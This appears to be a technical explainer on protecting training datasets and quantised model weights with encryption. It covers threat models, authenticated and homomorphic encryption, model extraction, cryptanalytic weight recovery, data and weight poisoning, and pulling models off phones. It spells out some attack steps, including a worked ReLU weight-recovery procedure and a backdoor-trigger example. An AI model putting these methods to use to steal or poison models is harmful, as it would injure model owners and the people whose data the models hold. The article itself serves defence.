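# Encrypting training data and quantised models against theft and tampering

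## Training data, quantised weights and the kinds of encryption

Encryption turns readable data into ciphertext, which looks random to anyone without the key. Banks and hospitals have long used it to protect stored files and messages. Machine-learning systems need it too, but a neural network has to do arithmetic on its data, and most encryption prevents useful arithmetic until the data is decrypted.

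A machine-learning system has two assets worth stealing or tampering with, a dataset and a file of weights. A labelled dataset contains examples with the right answers attached, such as X-rays that radiologists have marked "fracture" or "no fracture". A language model learns mostly from plain text, and then from examples that people have written or graded. Weights are the numbers by which a network multiplies its inputs, and training adjusts them until the network's answers agree with the labels. Anyone who has the finished weights and knows the network's architecture (how its layers fit together) can run the model.

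### What a thief or a saboteur gains

In *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, a survey of model theft, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023) observe that gathering and labelling samples often takes human experts. This makes labelled data expensive, and someone who copies the finished dataset gets it without paying for that work.

The dataset may also reveal its owner's methods. In March 2026 attackers broke into Mercor, a company that recruits doctors, lawyers and engineers to produce training data for the large AI laboratories, and exposed about four terabytes. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), the data may have included the Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people. Mercor's clients were more alarmed by the possible loss of their labelling protocols, data selection criteria and training strategies, and Meta suspended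 its work with the company.

Datasets can also contain things that nobody meant to include. Ayrey (2026), in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*, searched every public dataset on the sharing platform Hugging Face and found 221,303 working credentials (passwords and access keys). Anyone could have obtained these without stealing the datasets, but there is little reason to think that private datasets are cleaner.

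The gain from stealing weights is easier to price. The research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models, and a thief avoids these costs. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words) by RAND's estimate, and a person who runs a private copy escapes the owner's restrictions and monitoring. Many firms start from a model that anyone can download and adjust a small subset of its weights. *Kraken* (2026), a study of attacks that recover weights from a chip's electromagnetic emissions, notes that an attacker then has to extract only the adjusted subset.

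Encrypting a model file does not protect against model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model's behaviour or parameters by sending it queries and recording the answers. In September 2026, US agencies warned that six China-based firms had used large-scale campaigns of this kind against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The campaigns show how much a model's abilities are worth to a competitor, but they require different defences from file theft.

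Sabotage spoils the data or model but leaves it with the owner. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, uses the term data poisoning for inserting or modifying training samples and model poisoning for tampering with the model's parameters. Crude poisoning makes the model worse for everyone, and the owner will probably notice, but a backdoor is harder to detect. Suppose an attacker adds a small white square to the corner of some X-rays of fractures and relabels them "no fracture". The network learns the association, behaves normally on clean images during testing, and later reports no fracture in any image with the square. An attacker who can write to the weights file can plant a backdoor there without touching the data.

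### From collection to deployment

Security engineers classify data as at rest when it is in storage, in transit when it travels over a network, and in use while a processor computes on it. The same file passes through all three states, often several times a day.

In the X-ray example, each hospital sends its images to a central store, so they are in transit and then at rest on a disk. When training starts, a program reads them in batches into the memory of a graphics processor. The images and the weights are both in use while the processor runs each batch through the network, measures the error and adjusts the weights. Every so often the program saves a checkpoint, a complete copy of the current weights, to disk. An owner who carefully protects the final file can easily forget these earlier copies. After training, the dataset is at rest again until someone retrains or audits the model. The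 weights are in transit to a hospital's server or a doctor's tablet, at rest once stored there, and in use whenever somebody submits an image.

Data sent to a deployed model also needs protection, because the patient's image is at least as sensitive as the ones in the training set. *FBAN* (Xiong, Miyaji and Chen, 2026) studies a service where this need is acute, one that uses the timing and pressure of touches to keep checking whether the person holding a phone is its owner. If the phone sends this data to a cloud server for scoring, an encrypted connection protects it in transit, but the server can read all of it.

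Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025) concluded that many risks to AI data are risks to data in general, which access controls, monitoring and robust encryption could mitigate, although some do not map well onto existing practice. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with the FBI and partners in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, recommends encrypting data at rest, in transit and during processing. Encryption is routine for disks and networks but much harder during processing, because an ordinary processor needs the actual numbers to multiply them. The guidance suggests secure enclaves, which are isolated areas for computation, and warns that the amount of computation required may limit some of the other privacy techniques.

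### Quantisation

Training usually produces each weight as a floating-point number, the binary cousin of scientific notation, which takes up 16 or 32 bits. Quantisation replaces these numbers with small integers, typically of 8 or 4 bits, according to the formula

q = round(x/s) + z

Here x is the original number and q is the integer stored in the file. The scale s is the size of one step, and the zero-point z is the integer that represents zero. If x = 0.37, s = 0.01 and z = 0, then x / s = 37, which needs no rounding, so q = 37. To recover the weight, software computes s × (q − z), which is 0.01 × 37 = 0.37.

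Most weights are not restored exactly. A weight of 0.374 also becomes 37 and returns as 0.37, an error of 0.004. The error never exceeds half a step as long as the weight fits the range. Signed 8-bit integers run from −128 to 127, which at this scale covers −1.28 to 1.27, so a weight of 2.5 would be clipped to 1.27. A larger scale would make room for it but round all the other weights more coarsely, so many formats give each small block of weights its own scale.

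The zero-point matters when the integers cannot be negative. If they run from 0 to 255, setting z = 128 lets them represent both negative and positive values, and −0.37 becomes −37 + 128 = 91. *Quantizing deep convolutional networks for efficient inference* (2018) explains that z must be an integer so that zero is represented exactly, because networks that process images often pad the edges with zeros. The scheme goes back at least to *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference* (2017), which used it to run networks on phone processors with only integer arithmetic. Xiong and colleagues still use the same formula in 2026, with clipping explicitly included.

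Quantising the 175 billion weights of OpenAI's GPT-3 from two bytes each to half a byte each shrinks them from 350 gigabytes to 87.5, plus a little for the scales. *Mixed-Precision Quantization for Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives about 90 gigabytes for the 4-bit version, and cites methods that lose less than 1% in average accuracy when they compress models of this type to 4 bits. *Integer-Exact Microscaling* (2026) points out that on personal hardware the bottleneck in generating text is moving the weights out of memory, so using fewer bytes per weight also speeds up output.

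RAND counted on the size of frontier models, up to terabytes, to make theft easier to notice or prevent. Quantising the weights from 16 bits to 4 weakens that defence by cutting their size by three quarters. It also puts capable models on laptops and phones, where the owner of the weights does not control the machine.

However, a model stored in a small file does not necessarily use integer arithmetic. *Integer-Exact Microscaling* describes deployed 4-bit formats that software converts back to 16-bit floating point inside each multiplication. Some low-bit formats are not even stored as integers. *INT v.s. FP* (2025) compares integer formats with 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats, which hardware makers increasingly favour because they handle rare, very large values better. These differences do not affect ordinary encryption, but they matter a great deal for some kinds of encryption that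 allow computation on encrypted data.

### Keys and conventional encryption

A key is a string of random bits that determines how an encryption method scrambles its input. The method is public and only the key is secret. AES-256, which the NSA guidance describes as the de facto industry standard, uses 256-bit keys. There are about 10^77 possible keys, far too many to try. With encryption, the owner of a 90-gigabyte model only has to keep the 32-byte key secret, but anyone who obtains both the key and the ciphertext has the model.

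Conventional encryption, such as AES, uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. In one common mode, AES uses the key to generate a long stream of random-looking bits. Each 1 in the stream flips the corresponding bit of the file, and each 0 leaves it unchanged. For example, the quantised weight 37 is 00100101 in binary. If the stream at that position is 10110110, the disk stores 10010011, or 147. Applying the same stream again restores 37. Multiplying a pixel by 147 instead of 37 would give a useless result, so the weights have to be decrypted before the model can run. AES treats every file as bytes, whether they encode integers or floating-point numbers, so quantisation helps only by leaving fewer bytes to process.

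### Secrecy without protection from change

An attacker who does not have the key can still flip the leftmost bit of the encrypted byte on the disk, changing 10010011 to 00010011. The byte then decrypts to 10100101, which a signed 8-bit format reads as −91. This changes the weight from 0.37 to −0.91 without the attacker learning either value. One altered weight may do little harm, but the attacker can alter many in the same way.

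In this example confidentiality holds and integrity fails. Confidentiality means that outsiders cannot read something. Integrity means that the owner can prevent a change to it, or at least detect one. The opposite failure is a plain leak. By RAND's count in 2024, this had already happened once, and perhaps twice, to a leading model: the press had reported leaks of Meta's language model in 2023 and of one from the French company Mistral in 2024. A leak of that sort need not change a single bit of the owner's copy. Integrity is intact and the secret is gone for good. (Readers of the machine-learning literature will often find "privacy" where security engineers would write "confidentiality", as Vassilev and colleagues note.)

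Authenticated encryption detects tampering such as the flipped bit. It is conventional encryption with a short tag, which software computes from the ciphertext and the key and stores with the file. Before decrypting, the software recomputes the tag and rejects the file if the result differs from the stored tag. An attacker can still flip bits but cannot produce a matching tag without the key. AES-GCM, a widely used version, combines the bit-stream method above with such a tag. Authenticated encryption detects only changes made after encryption, so the tag would still match if someone had poisoned the X-rays before the hospital encrypted them.

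### Public keys, and computing without the key

Conventional encryption requires both parties to share a key, and public-key encryption lets them do this even if they have never met. Each owner has a pair of keys and publishes one of them. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message that only the owner's private key can decrypt. Because the method is slow, people rarely apply it to large files. A hospital that wants to send its dataset to a cloud company would encrypt the images with a fresh AES key, encrypt that key with the company's public key, and send both. Digital signatures also use a key pair. The owner signs a file with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check who signed it and that nobody has changed it since. Large quantum computers are not expected to break AES-256, but they would break the older public-key methods, so the NSA guidance calls for quantum-resistant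 signatures on training data.

With all of these methods, whoever does the computing must first decrypt. Homomorphic encryption instead lets someone without the secret key compute on ciphertexts and get an encrypted result. Whoever holds the secret key can then decrypt the result to get the same answer as computing on the original numbers, either exactly or approximately, depending on the scheme.

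Integers matter here because TFHE, the homomorphic scheme that Xiong and colleagues chose for their phone-checking service, does exact arithmetic and table lookups on small integers. Zama, a company that builds such software, explained in an older post, *Quantization of Neural Networks for Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, that the software could multiply only by integers and that its lookup tables typically had at most 128 entries. A table of that size covers every value of a 7-bit integer, while a table for 32-bit floating-point numbers would need about four billion entries. Zama therefore quantised a small digit-recognition network to 6 bits, and its accuracy, which had been 97%, fell by only 0.07%. Recognising handwritten digits is an easy test, and the post's code is now obsolete, but running networks under homomorphic encryption still relies on small integers. *Encrypt What Matters* (2026)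 does this for image networks, with weights between −7 and 7 and 4-bit values passing between the layers.

CKKS is a homomorphic scheme that does approximate arithmetic on long vectors of real numbers, so a network does not have to be quantised to run under it. *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* (2026) calls it the most widely adopted scheme for encrypted neural networks.

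## Deciding who the attacker is

Every kind of encryption works against some people and does nothing about others. AES defeats a burglar who walks off with a disk, but not the administrator who unlocks that disk every morning. Choosing a scheme therefore starts with a description of the attacker, which security engineers call a threat model. Four questions produce a usable one:

1. Which asset matters: the training data, the weights, or the inputs that people send to the finished model? Does the owner fear that someone will read it, or that someone will change it?
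2. Where does the attacker stand: next to a stolen disk, inside a rented server, in front of a phone, at the far end of an internet connection, or in the owner's own office?
3. Can the attacker read the asset, alter it, or only send queries and look at the answers?
4. Who holds the key, and on which machine does decryption happen?

Whether encryption stops an attacker often depends on where the key is used. A machine that decrypts a file holds the readable contents in memory, so whoever controls the machine can read them unless special hardware prevents it.

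### Six attackers

| Attacker | Position and powers | What the owner must deny them |
|---|---|---|
| Thief of stored files | Copies a disk, a backup or a checkpoint, but sees no computation | The key, and any unencrypted copy |
| Honest-but-curious server | Computes correctly, but tries to learn from whatever it sees | Readable data and weights, even during the computation |
| Malicious server | Has the same view, and may also alter the data, the weights or the computation | Readable data and weights, and any change that the owner would not notice |
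| Device holder | Controls the machine on which someone else's model runs | A complete, usable set of weights, in storage or in memory |
| Querying user | Sends inputs and reads the answers, with permission | Answers numerous or detailed enough to copy the model or expose its training data |
| Insider with the key | Decrypts files as part of the job | Use of the key alone and unrecorded, and a way to carry the decrypted files out |

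*RobPI* (Xue, Zheng and Lou, 2026), a study of users who abuse encrypted services, gives a reason for assuming that the server will behave in an "honest-but-curious" way. A single company runs the server, with strict access controls and a reputation to lose, whereas it has many clients and only one of them has to cheat. That is a fair point about the company, but it does not cover a criminal who has broken into the company's machines. An owner who worries about break-ins should plan for a malicious server.

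Encryption alone does nothing against an insider whose job requires decrypting the files, or against malware running under an administrator's account, which has the same access. The owner also has to restrict the use of the key by giving it to few people, requiring two of them to approve an export, keeping the key in a device that uses it without revealing it, and logging every use.

### Three cases

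A hospital that wants to train a fracture detector on rented graphics processors mostly fears that someone will read its main asset, the patients' X-rays. If it encrypts the images but lets the cloud provider manage the keys, a thief who steals a disk can't read them, but the provider can. If the hospital keeps the keys and uploads only ciphertext, the provider can't read the stored images either, but ordinary training requires decrypting them on the provider's machine. To shut out an honest-but-curious provider, the hospital must keep the images unreadable during training too. Against a malicious provider, it must also be able to detect relabelled images or altered weights. If the hospital decides that a contract and the law are enough protection against the provider, it can legitimately answer the four questions by defending only against thieves, which is far cheaper.

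When a company ships a 4-bit model inside a phone app, the training data never reaches the phone. The company needs to protect the weights, and the attacker could be anyone who installs the app. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on AI models in phone apps, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) distinguish attackers who control the model's inputs, those who can access the model file and those who observe the model as it runs. They consider file access one of the more practical assumptions, because attackers can take the app apart on their own phones. An attacker may be able to find an unencrypted model just by searching the unpacked app for a known file extension such as ".tflite".

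Encrypting the file defeats that search. But if the app works offline, the phone must also hold the key, or whatever the app needs to reconstruct it, and attackers have copied decrypted models from memory. The company has to keep the device holder from getting usable weights from either the file or memory. It also can't count queries while the phone is offline.

The developer of a large model usually keeps its weights on machines it controls. An outside thief needs both the encrypted file and the key, so the developer has to keep the two apart, including for checkpoints and backups. It is harder to work out how many people and programs can already decrypt the weights. Training jobs, evaluation scripts and the servers that answer customers all need readable weights, and each gives an insider a route to them. The developer must also prevent anyone from replacing the file unnoticed. Paying customers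 are possible attackers too, although they never have access to the file.

### Copying a model through its answers

A customer must be able to read the model's answers for the service to be useful. Each answer shows what the model returns for a particular input, and a customer who collects enough of them has a training set. Homomorphic encryption does not prevent this, because the customer still receives a readable answer. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) pointed out that the whole field of secure inference assumes that a network's outputs do not reveal its weights.

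The most common form of model extraction copies the target model's behaviour. The attacker sends the target inputs, such as public photographs, and records the answers. The attacker then trains a new network on these pairs, as if human experts had labelled the photographs. Some attackers repeat the process, choosing the inputs from which the copy would learn most. This reduces the number of queries. Oliynyk and colleagues trace the technique to active learning, a branch of machine learning.

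A service can return a probability for each class ("fracture, 90%") or only the most likely label. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) found that rounding the probabilities weakened its attacks on several kinds of model, but the weakened attacks still did much better than attacks using labels alone. Label-only attacks have since improved a great deal. *D-ADD* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites one whose copies reached about 93% of the target's performance on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs.

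Quantising a model does little to stop attackers from copying it. *Breaking TinyML* (2026) copied an 8-bit image model using only the labels it returned, and the copies agreed with the original on 82.7% to 83.8% of answers, much the same as for a full-precision model. The attackers then used the copies to design misleading images, which cut the original's accuracy from 85.3% to 38%. So a copy too rough to sell can still be useful for sabotage. *How Vulnerable Are Edge LLMs?* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested language models. After training on answers to 500 carefully varied questions, the small copies scored 82.7 in the 8-bit experiment and 82.9 in the 4-bit one on a measure of text similarity, against about 80 with ordinary questions. These gains are modest, and the original itself scored only about 84, but the coarser weights gave no visible protection.

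Khaled, Gohring de Magalhães and Nicolescu (2025), in *DivQAT*, built a defence into quantisation itself. In ordinary quantisation-aware training, the network practises with rounded weights so that it learns to tolerate them. DivQAT adds a term to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = cross-entropy − α × KL(quantised ‖ original)

Cross-entropy is the usual penalty for giving the right label too low a probability. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the quantised model's probabilities are from those of the original, full-precision model. Because of the minus sign, training rewards a larger divergence, and α sets how strongly. Ideally the model still answers "fracture", but with a percentage that misleads anyone who trains a model on it.

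The table gives percentage error rates for the owner's model and then for the thief's copy. The attack is KnockoffNets, which uses public images and here made 50,000 queries. Deception is an older defence that distorts the probabilities after training.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | DivQAT | Ordinary + Deception | DivQAT + Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 15.5 / 20.4 | 20.0 / 23.5 | 15.6 / 24.2 | 16.2 / 26.9 |
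| CIFAR-100 | 36.3 / 58.5 | 42.4 / 65.3 | 36.4 / 65.3 | 36.9 / 69.5 |
| Traffic signs | 7.2 / 50.2 | 6.9 / 52.0 | 7.2 / 51.7 | 7.0 / 59.4 |
| House numbers | 5.8 / 9.2 | 9.3 / 21.0 | 5.8 / 18.4 | 5.6 / 20.6 |

On CIFAR-10, DivQAT alone lowered the owner's accuracy by 4.5 percentage points and the thief's by only 3.1. Deception alone lowered the thief's accuracy slightly more than DivQAT did and barely changed the owner's. The paper puts DivQAT's greatest loss of accuracy at 3.66 points relative to the full-precision model, but the loss reaches 6.05 points relative to ordinary quantisation-aware training, which an owner would otherwise use.

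The combination looks much better. It lowers the owner's accuracy by at most 0.7 points and the thief's by between 6 and 11. DivQAT also ruined some copies made by two attacks that generate their own images. On images of house numbers, the copies' error rates rose from under 7% to 84% and 92%. But those attacks made 20 million queries each, and a sensible thief would use KnockoffNets. Khaled and colleagues do not claim any protection against a thief who needs only labels.

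### Recovering the weights exactly

A cryptanalytic attack tries to recover a model's weights or an exact equivalent. It exploits a common kind of neuron, the ReLU, which multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the results, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. *Train to Defend* (Kurian and Aysu, 2025) illustrates the attack with a network of two inputs and two hidden neurons. In such a network, neuron A might have weights 2 and 6, neuron B might have weights 5 and 1, and the output might be 0.5 × A + 3 × B. The attacker knows the layout but none of the numbers.

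1. The attacker moves the input along a line and watches the output, which changes at a steady rate until a neuron switches on or off. Neuron A switches at the input (3, −1), for example, because 2 × 3 + 6 × (−1) = 0. Neuron B is on at that point and stays on.
2. Just past the switch, with both neurons on, the output rises by 16 per unit of the first input and by 6 per unit of the second. Just before it, with A off, the rates are 15 and 3. The differences are 1 and 3, so A's second weight is three times its first. B's contribution has cancelled out.
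3. The attacker repeats this at many switching points and sorts the measurements by neuron. The overall scale does not matter, because doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves every answer unchanged. The sign does matter, since weights of −2 and −6 have the same ratio but switch the neuron on in the opposite direction. Further tests settle it.
4. Once the first layer is known, the attacker can calculate what it passes on for any input, and attacks the second layer in the same way. The last layer takes only a set of linear equations.

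In Kurian and Aysu's tests, the attack succeeded against networks with roughly 6,000 to 100,000 parameters in 14 minutes to 4 hours, using about 650,000 to 12 million queries. Their defence, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, adds a training penalty for differences between neurons in the same layer, so that the neurons become similar and switch together. If A and B both switched during one measurement, the attacker would get differences of 16 and 6, a ratio that is right for neither neuron. Networks trained this way resisted the attack for 48 hours, and their accuracy changed by less than 1%. Protecting the first layer was enough, because the attack must recover that layer before it can reach the second.

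In NC State's announcement, *Researchers Unveil First-Ever Defense Against Cryptanalytic Attacks on AI*, Aysu predicted that people would eventually find a way around such measures. About a year later, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a way around the defence in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*. They checked whether the similar neurons switch together and found that they almost never do. At the three smallest step sizes, none of the measurements on six protected networks crossed two switching points.

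The old attack software had failed at the sorting in step 3. It assigned two measurements to the same neuron if about ten of their 784 weight ratios agreed, so when neurons were similar it lumped the entire layer together. Wu and colleagues compared all the weights at once and also checked the bias, a constant that each neuron adds to its sum. This raised recovery of the first layer's weight ratios and biases from 0% to 100% on all six networks, with errors below one part in five million. They did not go beyond the first layer, but the defence depended on attackers being unable to recover it.

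These attacks do not yet threaten large language models. According to *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), they need high-precision arithmetic, typically 64-bit, and work only on fairly small or simple networks. A 4-bit model that also rounds the values passing between its layers would probably blur the tiny changes in slope that the attacker measures. Relying on that would be rash. Rounding the outputs also seemed to defeat the original attack, but Wu and colleagues report that other researchers overcame this defence by measuring over wider intervals.

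### Training data in the answers

A model's answers can also expose its training data. In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether the model was trained on it. Networks tend to give more confident answers on their training examples, so an unusually confident answer is evidence that the record was among them. If a hospital trained its model only on scans of a cancer clinic's patients, confirming that someone's scan was in the training set reveals that the person attended the clinic. In model inversion, the attacker tries to reconstruct features of the training data from the model's outputs.

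Model extraction can increase the risk of exposing training data. Some of the attacks in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* leaked training data along with the model, and a thief who has a good copy can examine it without a query limit.

Encrypting the dataset does not help here, even if it stays encrypted throughout training, because the attacker gets the information from the finished model. The usual countermeasure is differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit how much any one record can affect the model. Returning labels without probabilities also gives the attacker less information.

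### Queries that the server cannot read

Since encryption can't stop extraction, owners try to detect it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese laboratories. A prompt asking for careful data analysis looks innocent on its own, but not when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations on it. The NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory on the Chinese campaigns (2026) describes how the operators spread requests over several providers to avoid detection at any single point. In a similar operation, the operators got the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models by manipulating ordinary interactions. OpenAI stressed in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that they had not broken its encryption.

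Mei and colleagues automated this kind of detection for image models. Their software keeps a window of recent queries from each account, compares them with the training data, and returns random labels to accounts whose queries look too different.

Homomorphic encryption removes that option, because the server never sees a readable query. This protects a patient from a curious operator, but it would leave software like Mei's with nothing to compare. The operator can still see who is asking, how often, from which address and with which payment method. Anthropic used evidence of this sort to identify the laboratories, and limits on the number of queries would still work, but the operator could no longer spot repetition in the content of the queries.

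Xue and colleagues studied what a malicious client can do under this encryption. Their attacker wants to manipulate the model's answers rather than steal the model, for instance to make a face-recognition system accept a stranger as an administrator. The attacker makes a small change to the photograph and decrypts the new scores, then keeps the change if it helped or tries the opposite if it did not. The attacker starts with broad patterns across the image and moves on to finer detail, in smaller and smaller steps.

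On CIFAR-10, the attack produced a wrong answer of the attacker's choice in 94% of attempts, using an average of 202 queries. The better of two earlier methods succeeded in 74%, using 302. This is a real improvement, but a third fewer queries is less than the three- to eightfold reduction claimed in the paper's abstract. When any wrong answer would do, the number of queries hardly changed, although the success rate rose.

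In the RobPI defence, the server adds random noise to the encrypted scores without having to read anything, so the attacker often can't tell whether a change helped. Noise added to the input would work less well, because it fades as it passes through the polynomial functions that encrypted networks use in place of ReLU. When the network was trained to handle the noise, the defence stopped 91.9% of attempts to obtain a chosen wrong answer, but only 63.4% of attempts to obtain any wrong answer.

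A client can also send the same image several times and average the scores to cancel the noise. The server would not detect the repetition, because homomorphic encryption produces a different ciphertext each time. Averaging reduced the two protection rates to 83.5% and 54.8% at worst, and noise with a non-zero average restored them to 90.7% and 64.2%. Those tests limited the attacker to a few hundred queries in total, including repeats. A client with thousands of queries could repeat each image far more often.

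## Encrypting dataset and model files in storage

An attacker who steals stored files is the easiest kind to stop. Conventional encryption does this with little overhead and without changing the model, as long as the owner protects the keys and encrypts every copy of the file.

### Chunks and keys

A model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up 140 GB. Encrypting such a file usually goes like this:

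1. The software splits the file into chunks. AES-GCM can encrypt only about 69 GB in one go, so a file of this size needs splitting anyway. Smaller chunks also let a program load one layer of the network without decrypting the rest.
2. The software generates a random data key and encrypts each chunk with a fresh nonce, a number that it must never use twice with the same key. The nonce gives each chunk a different bit stream. It need not be secret, so the software stores it with the chunk's tag.
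3. The software encrypts the data key under a master key, which engineers call wrapping. The wrapped data key can travel with the file, because it is useless without the master key.
4. The owner keeps the master key somewhere else, ideally in a key-management service that unwraps data keys for approved programs and never reveals the master key.
5. When a program loads the model, it obtains the data key, checks the tags and decrypts the chunks into memory.
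6. From time to time the owner rotates the master key, which means replacing it with a new one. To revoke someone's access, the owner tells the service to refuse their requests.

*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds a version of this procedure into Safetensors, a popular file format for language models. Each chunk is a tensor, one of the arrays of weights that make up a network, and has its own random data key and nonce. The header stays readable so that existing software can find each tensor, and a digital signature protects it from changes. The header lists the tensors' names and shapes, so a thief can still work out much of the model's architecture, but not its weights. Encrypting all 707 tensors of Qwen3-32B, a model of about 65 GB, made the file only 178 KB larger.

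Wrapping the data keys makes it quick to rotate the master key. For this model, the owner would re-encrypt 707 data keys of 32 bytes each, about 23 KB in all, and sign the header again. The 65 GB of weights would need re-encrypting only if a data key had leaked.

Revoking access is less reliable. In CryptoTensors, a key server checks conditions written into the file, such as which device is making the request, and then sends the master key to the program. A customer who has saved that key can keep using it after the server starts refusing requests.

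Some owners may soon have to rewrap their keys quickly. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their unreleased models had helped researchers find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm but urged a faster move to post-quantum standards, which replace the older public-key methods and leave AES in place. This suggests that data keys wrapped under an older public key are at greater risk than those wrapped with AES. Rewrapping them does not protect copies that a thief already has.

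### Encrypting a dataset with Datumaro

Datumaro, part of Intel's OpenVINO collection of AI software, is a tool for managing image datasets. According to OpenVINO's *Encrypt Your Dataset and Train Your Model with It Directly*, a single option in the export command encrypts the images and their annotations, such as labels and the boxes drawn around objects. Datumaro uses Fernet, an authenticated encryption scheme based on AES. It generates a random 32-byte key and saves it as a 50-character string in secret_key.txt.

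It puts the key file in the same folder as the encrypted dataset. The instructions tell users to move the key file, and OpenVINO's worked example, *Encrypt Your Dataset*, adds that they must never lose it. If a user misses the instruction to move it and uploads the whole folder to cloud storage, anyone who steals the folder gets both the ciphertext and the key.

Users should also check what they have encrypted. One setting in Datumaro encrypts the annotations and leaves the images readable. This setting would suit a company that has paid experts to label public photographs, but a hospital that chose it by mistake would leave its patients' X-rays unencrypted.

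OpenVINO's training command requires the secret key to use an encrypted dataset, so the software must decrypt the images as it loads them, even though OpenVINO describes the dataset as usable for training "without decryption". The benefit is that the user doesn't have to write a readable copy of the dataset to disk, but the training machine can still read every image.

### Why accuracy does not change

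Decryption restores every bit of the original file, as when 147 turned back into the weight 37 in the earlier example. A model loaded from an encrypted file therefore has exactly the same weights as one loaded from an unencrypted file, and any difference in accuracy would be a bug. If the key is wrong or the disk has damaged the file, the tag check fails and the program does not load the model, so a slightly worse one cannot run unnoticed. Quantisation discards information, but the owner quantises the model before encrypting it, so encryption does not add to the loss.

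### What decryption costs

Modern processors have instructions for AES that make it very fast. Zhu and colleagues timed the loading of one encrypted tensor of about 300 MB. Decryption took 0.055 seconds, or about 5.6 GB per second. The whole load took 0.41 seconds, most of which the program spent copying the data from one part of memory to another.

At about 5 GB per second, decrypting the 140 GB model takes 28 seconds. Quantising it to 4 bits reduces the file to 35 GB, plus a little for the scales, and the decryption time to about 7 seconds. The program decrypts the file once, when it loads the model. After that, the weights are unencrypted in memory, and the model runs as fast as it would if the file had been stored unencrypted.

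Training reads the data many times and may have to decrypt it each time. Decrypting a terabyte of X-rays would take 200 seconds per pass. That is short compared with the hours such a pass usually takes, and the main processor can decrypt the next batch while the graphics processor works on the current one.

Real software can be much slower than these estimates. The table gives Zhu and colleagues' measurements for loading Qwen3-32B with two common Python libraries.

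| Library | Time, unencrypted | Time, encrypted | Peak memory, unencrypted | Peak memory, encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NumPy | 41.4 s | 95.0 s | 129 GB | 195 GB |
| PyTorch | 1.6 s | 95.3 s | 65 GB | 195 GB |

The PyTorch result looks so bad because the 65 GB file was almost certainly already in memory from an earlier run. No hard disk can deliver that much data in 1.6 seconds, and the test machine had 512 GB of memory and repeated each test 20 times. Reading the file from a disk like the one in the test would take at least four minutes, which would make an extra minute or so for encryption less noticeable.

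Decryption runs at 5.6 GB per second and takes only about 12 of the 95 seconds. Most of the rest is copying, which better software could reduce. The memory requirement is a more serious problem, because a machine with barely enough memory for the unencrypted model may be unable to load the encrypted one with this software.

### Models recovered from phones

CryptoTensors assumes an attacker who has the file but not the key. The protection ends when a program decrypts the weights to run the model. On the owner's own server this may be acceptable. On a phone, the device holder can watch the app do it. (Protected hardware can keep the decrypted weights out of the device holder's reach.)

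*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) was the first large study of how phone apps protect their models. Of 46,753 Android apps collected from American and Chinese app stores, 1,468 ran models on the phone, and 602 of those (41%) did not encrypt their models. On Google Play, only 26% of the apps that ran models on the phone protected them, compared with 66% on one of the Chinese stores.

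The researchers then tried to recover encrypted models from memory. They ran the apps on their own phones with freely available analysis tools, as an ordinary device holder could, and allowed two hours per app. They could not get the AI feature to work in 53 of the 82 apps, often because registration required a local phone number or bank account. They recovered decrypted models from 18 of the other 29 (62%, although the paper prints 66%). They had deliberately kept their method simple, so the 11 failed recoveries are not evidence of good protection.

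Many developers buy their apps' models from the same few suppliers, so those 18 successes exposed models used in 347 apps. One lending app stored an encrypted model inside an encrypted archive, which did not help because the app had to decrypt both before it could use the model. Most of the recovered models were still in memory after the apps had finished with them. Wiping them promptly would have given an attacker less time, but a model has to be readable while it runs.

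*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews a later study that extracted 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps. Attacks on memory that worked in the laboratory often failed on real apps. The review also covers DeMistify, an automated tool that let an attacker use the models in 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps. It identifies the parts of the app needed to run the model and generates scripts to operate them. DeMistify may have succeeded much more often than the memory attacks because an attacker who can run the model through the app has less need to find the key or recognise the weights in memory.

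Some developers have the app download the model each time instead of storing it. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025), a study of a Google service that checks images on Android phones for sensitive content, explains that this has the same weakness as encryption, because the app must still pass a readable model to the software that runs it. That software is usually open source, so an attacker with full control of the phone can work out where to intercept the model. The researchers didn't need to intercept SafetyCore's model because they recovered it from storage.

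In their 2026 survey, Huang and colleagues still consider theft from phones "far from trivial", because developers use their own encryption methods and unusual model formats. They add that watching a model run is practical on the attacker's own phone but much harder on someone else's. So for an app that works offline, encryption prevents casual copying and delays a determined thief by some hours or days. That protection is worth its small overhead, but a company should not put a model on customers' phones if its business depends on nobody ever extracting it.

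### Mistakes that undo the encryption

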